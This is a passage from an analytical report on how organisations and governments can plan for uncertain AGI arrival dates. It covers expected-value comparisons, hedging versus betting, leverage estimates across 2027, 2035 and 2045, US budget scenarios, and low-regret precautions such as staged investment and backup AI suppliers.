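| Redesigned course: share of benefit that comes in time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redesigned course: full benefit | £8 million | £3 million | £1 million |
| New degree: share of benefit that comes in time | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| New degree: full benefit | £8 million | £8 million | £8 million |

The redesigned course has an expected benefit of £3.45 million and the new degree £4.6 million. The degree is the better choice even though it would be useless if AI arrived early. The redesign is better only if the chance of arrival by 2030 is above about 34%, assuming the other two periods keep the same relative odds.

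### Ord's book

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to writing a book. He used to think that transformative AI was too close for him to write another after *The Precipice*, his book on the greatest risks to humanity. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including planning it, finding a publisher, writing it and waiting for people to read it. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

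The same book would keep about half of its value under Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, which has a median of 2030. It would need to be worth about twice as much as a project with immediate benefits, compared with 1.25 times as much under Ord's timelines. Switching between these forecasts changes the required value a good deal, but it doesn't rule the book out.

The calculation assumes that the book delivers either all of its benefit or none, but most books have their effect over many years. The chance that transformative AI had not yet arrived would fall from 80% in 2031 to 50% in 2038, Ord's median arrival date. If the book's benefit were spread evenly over those years, it would keep about 65% of its value.

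Ord also expects more people to work on AI safety and governance later, so an extra person can achieve more now. If that made immediate work 1.5 times as valuable, the book would have to be worth almost 1.9 times as much as the immediate project was before that increase. Even so, he guesses that a project needing five to ten years would remain a person's best option about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

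His examples show how much a long project can achieve, but he chose them knowing they had succeeded, so they don't show how often long projects succeed. Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. Hundreds of people now work in AI governance, which was an unfamiliar idea when he first heard of it ten years ago.

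### Hedging and betting

Hedging against early AGI limits the damage if AGI comes soon and leaves the organisation in reasonable shape if it doesn't, while betting on early AGI turns out well only if AGI comes soon. Ord describes hedging as giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. If a university had £5 million for AI preparations and saw a 20% chance of early arrival, it might hedge by spending £1.5 million on that case instead of the proportionate £1 million, whereas spending almost all the money on it would be a bet.

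The hedge and the bet also differ in how they would turn out. In the invented scores below, the hedge is a first-year programme that the university has tested with AI tutors and could expand quickly. The bet is to replace most of the university's lecturers now.

| Choice | AGI comes early | AGI comes late | Expected score if early arrival has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present plan | −8 | 10 | 6.4 |
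| Hedge | −2 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Bet | 12 | −6 | −2.4 |

The hedge scores one point lower than the present plan if AGI comes late and six points higher if it comes early, so it is the better choice when the chance of early arrival is above about 14%. The bet is better than the hedge only when that chance is above about 52%.

Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much and have begun to bet, though he isn't sure because he can't see all of their work. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* advises national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or doubtful about AI, which is closer to hedging than to the bet its title suggests. Negele and colleagues warn the European Union that investing too soon and failing to secure access to critical AI could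 each be very damaging.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges an argument often made by people who worry about AI risk, that they should concentrate on early arrival because few others are preparing for it and the danger would be greatest. The paper compares how much good a given effort would do, which it calls leverage, if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is.

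The comparison assumes that the world changes a lot between those dates. In 2027, today's leading American companies would probably still be ahead, and AI would have spread little outside software. By 2035, people would have had a decade to get used to AI as good as today's, though China might lead and investors might have abandoned today's leading companies. By 2045, the United States and China would be about equally likely to lead.

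For people trying to prevent an AI takeover (AI systems seizing power from humanity), leverage depends on how far they can reduce the risk and how good the future would be if they succeeded. Two researchers separately estimated the second factor. They assumed that the future's value depends almost entirely on reaching one of the best possible futures, which requires the world to avoid several failures. Each cell below gives both researchers' estimates, in the same order.

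| Chance of success, if AI does not take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all resources | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other catastrophe | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| People reason well about their values and reach compromises | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
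| Forethought's overall value | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

The researchers disagree about the overall value of the future by a factor of three to five, but both rate it highest if AI research is automated in 2035. They value that future 29% to 54% more than one in which automation happens in 2027, and 58% to 93% more than one in which it happens in 2045. The 93% appears to be wrong, because the first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this lowers the figure to about 75%.

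By these ratios, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 future should concentrate on the 2027 future only if they could cut the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may meet this condition. If little time remains, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and newcomers won't have time to learn the field.

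Forethought recommends that funders, by contrast, concentrate on dates nearer 2035. With only a year or two left, they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because new projects need time to find staff. By 2035 they could have built organisations and trained researchers, and might be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers that humans could safely control. They may also have more money by then. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, a rate that would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6 over eight years. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively recommends later dates, such as 2045, because it thinks humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives later.

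The choice of what to work on depends on how likely each future is, as well as on leverage. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk by two percentage points if AGI arrives in 2027 and by one if it arrives in 2035. On the first researcher's values, her leverage is 0.42 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. But if she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, working on 2035 has the higher expected value.

Forethought presents this as a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The two researchers say that several of their numbers are guesses they cannot fully explain, and that on another day they might have rated 2027 highest. The low value for 2045 depends heavily on their assumptions that China would have more influence by then and that this would make the future worse. They consider the method more important than the numbers. People using it consider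 how much their success would be worth as well as how likely they are to succeed.

### What carries over to a firm or university

Ord and Forethought are writing for people who want to reduce the risks of AI for the whole world. An ordinary organisation can use their method but should reach its own answers. For example, a university can ask what a new degree would be worth if AI rivalled its lecturers by 2045, rather than estimate who will control the world's resources that year.

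Their distinction between people and money is also useful. If AI tutors may arrive soon, the few staff who understand both teaching and AI should start testing them now, because anyone the university hired later might learn too slowly to help. The university can hold back much of its money until it knows what to buy. But it gains much less from delay, because its savings won't grow as the effective altruism community did. At 3% a year above inflation, they would grow by only 27% in eight years.

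The argument for doing neglected work doesn't apply to the university in the same way. If many people begin working on AI safety, one more person may add little. But other universities' preparations won't help this university repay its loan, so it has to prepare no matter how many others do.

Betting on one date for AGI is also much riskier for a single organisation than for a large community. Among thousands of people working on AI risk, some can prepare for AGI in 2027 and others for 2045, so the community is prepared for both. An author who finishes too late loses one book, but a university could lose its students and close if it dismisses its lecturers too early, so it has to hedge within its own budget.

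Ord is less keen on plans that depend on today's governments, leading companies and technologies, because these may be gone if AGI arrives late. His advice applies to almost everyone. For example, a firm that trains all its staff to use one company's AI product is depending on that company and its product to last. Teaching staff to check AI's work, whichever system produced it, is more likely to remain useful.

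### Four scenarios for the US budget

Governments have to prepare for different economic effects of AI as well as different arrival dates for AGI. Dynan and colleagues use four scenarios for the next thirty years and give none of them a probability.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Fall in federal debt by the end, compared with the baseline |
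|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income | 39% of GDP |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | Unemployment 1 point higher, labour force participation 1 point lower | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP |
| Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment 2 points higher, participation 4 points lower | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP |

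Debt rises so much in the baseline, from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% three decades later, that it still rises in all four scenarios. "Capital wins" has twice as much extra growth as "Rising inequality" but the same effect on debt, because the government taxes capital more lightly than work. If the richest fifth received the extra income through wages as well as investments, debt would end up below the baseline by 94% of GDP instead of 49%. In "Job losses and new jobs", about 3 million people are out of work or have left the labour force because of AI at any one time. By comparison, the United States lost 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007.

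Dynan and colleagues suggest adopting some policies now that could help in several scenarios. For example, the government could start a small, modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the lapsed programme that Elmendorf wants to revive, or buy a modest amount of company shares through a public fund. It could then expand either policy faster than if it had to start from nothing. Dynan and colleagues did not test these examples in each scenario or estimate their costs.

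Adjustment assistance seems useful in more scenarios than the fund, because workers will keep losing jobs to trade and older technologies even if AI advances less than expected. The old programme included wage insurance, which paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 to $40,000 would receive $4,000 a year. Research that Dynan and colleagues cite found that eligible workers were more likely to find jobs, and that their long-run earnings were not notably different.

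Short training programmes that work closely with local employers have raised earnings substantially, but many others have achieved little. The programme's own training and other support raised earnings over the following decade, though the effect faded towards the end. In "Capital wins", there may be too few jobs for retrained workers, so much of the money spent on training would be wasted.

A public fund would help most in "Capital wins", because it would give the public a share of profits that would otherwise go to the rich. Waiting could make the fund harder to set up, since the rich might use their growing wealth to resist it. But the fund could lose money if AI companies failed to meet investors' expectations. If the government borrowed $50 billion at 4% to buy shares and they fell by 30% in a year, it would be $17 billion worse off.

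Dynan and colleagues also suggest writing automatic triggers into law, such as starting assistance when unemployment stays above a set level. A trigger based only on unemployment would miss the inequality in their "Rising inequality" scenario, where nobody loses a job. It would also miss many of the lost jobs in "Capital wins", where many people stop looking for work and so no longer count as unemployed. A government would therefore also need to track labour force participation and the share of income that goes to capital.

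Dynan and colleagues think AI could have little effect on the economy, but they include no scenario for this because it would raise few new budget questions. Precautions against AI are most likely to be wasted in that case, so anyone who calls a policy robust should also test it against such a scenario.

### Resilience to AI accidents

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) recommends resilience as a hedge against several kinds of AI future. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because companies are connecting unpredictable systems to complicated networks. He therefore advises companies and countries to maximise the benefit of AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, instead of simply adopting it as fast as possible.

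He describes four futures that range from a large net benefit to a large net cost, and uses an invented example to show how resilience could matter. A company gains £100,000 a year from AI but loses £90,000 to accidents, which leaves £10,000. A rival with the same gains but 5% lower accident costs is left with £14,500. Even if the rival starts three years later, its total gains overtake the first company's almost ten years after the first company started.

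The value of resilience depends more on how much damage AI causes than on when AGI arrives. If accidents cost the first company only £10,000 a year, the rival gains £500 a year on it and would need more than 500 years to catch up. If accidents cost £102,000 a year, the first company loses money every year while the rival makes a small profit.

Jackson recommends limiting what AI agents can do. A firm could cap the number of orders an agent places in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't produce thousands of orders. The firm could also restrict the agent's access, keep a way to switch the agent off and include AI failures in its emergency plans. Such limits slow useful work, and Jackson accepts that maintaining ways to operate without AI has real costs. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

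His case depends mainly on reasoning and comparisons with earlier dangers, such as terrorism after 2001, and he doesn't measure whether resilient companies perform better. He also acknowledges that a firm can still suffer, despite its own precautions, when an accident spreads from a careless firm. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related argument about a whole country. They propose that the United States deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry more resilient, instead of joining an all-out race to AGI.

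### Precautions for a single organisation

Staged investment means committing money in parts and deciding on each part later. The university could build one 300-seat theatre for £17 million and decide later whether to add a second at the same price, instead of building a 600-seat theatre for £30 million now. It saves £13 million if large lectures decline and it needs only one. If students keep filling large lectures, it has to build both and wastes £4 million. Building in stages is cheaper on average if the chance of needing only one is above about 24%. The support for staged investment comes mainly from the theory of option value, and the numbers depend on the building.

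Shorter commitments work in a similar way. The insurance company with the fifteen-year lease might pay £1 million a year, or £1.05 million for the right to leave after seven years. If it never uses that right, it will have paid an extra £750,000. If AI halves the number of desks it needs and the company moves after seven years to an office at £500,000 a year, it saves a net £3.65 million over the fifteen years. The clause is worth buying if the chance of leaving is above about 17%, or a higher figure if the company could easily sublet its spare floors.

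A firm may also want to be able to replace its AI supplier quickly. A second contract and regular tests might cost £40,000 a year. If losing the main supplier without a backup would cost £500,000, the precaution is worth paying for when the yearly chance of that loss is above 8%. The pauses and access restrictions of 2026 show that a firm can lose its supplier for reasons other than bankruptcy. But one government order or industry-wide pause could affect both suppliers. If the second supplier were also unavailable in half of the cases where the main one was lost, the yearly chance would have to be above 16%. A supplier in another country, or a model the firm can run on its own computers, might be a better backup.

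People who keep their skills can take over when AI fails and notice when it is wrong. Suppose a hospital uses AI on 100,000 scans a year and asks its radiologists to read 5% of them without help. If each of those takes five minutes longer, the practice takes about 420 extra hours a year, or roughly a quarter of one radiologist's time. That time is wasted if AI becomes so reliable that nobody ever needs to step in. Jackson's argument for keeping manual fallbacks supports this kind of practice, but he gives no evidence on how much people need. The hospital could find out by comparing radiologists who practise different amounts.

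### Are any measures "no-regret"?

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) proposes several "no-regret steps" as the foundation of a national strategy. Taken literally, a no-regret step must be at least as good as every alternative, including doing nothing, in every future, and none of the precautions above meets that standard.

| Precaution | Regret if the organisation pays for it and doesn't need it | Regret if the organisation needs it and doesn't have it |
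|---|---|---|
| Two smaller theatres | £4 million | £13 million |
| Right to leave the office early | £750,000 | £3.65 million |
| Second AI supplier, for one year | £40,000 | £460,000 |

"Low-regret" would be a more accurate name for these measures, provided planners also say how likely they are to need them. A firm with a 1% chance of losing its main AI supplier would be wrong to pay £40,000 for a second one, even though that is much less than £460,000. Small costs also add up. Ten measures at £200,000 each would cost the university £2 million, which it could otherwise spend on teaching.

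Some measures come close to the literal standard because they would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving. Jackson's example is stronger defences against disease, which would also help in natural outbreaks. For the university, one such measure is a list of every contract that runs beyond 2030, with the cost of leaving it early. The finance office might need a week to write the list, and could use it whenever the university has to save money. If an organisation has not taken such an obviously useful step, it should check whether the step has a hidden drawback or whether nobody is responsible for it.
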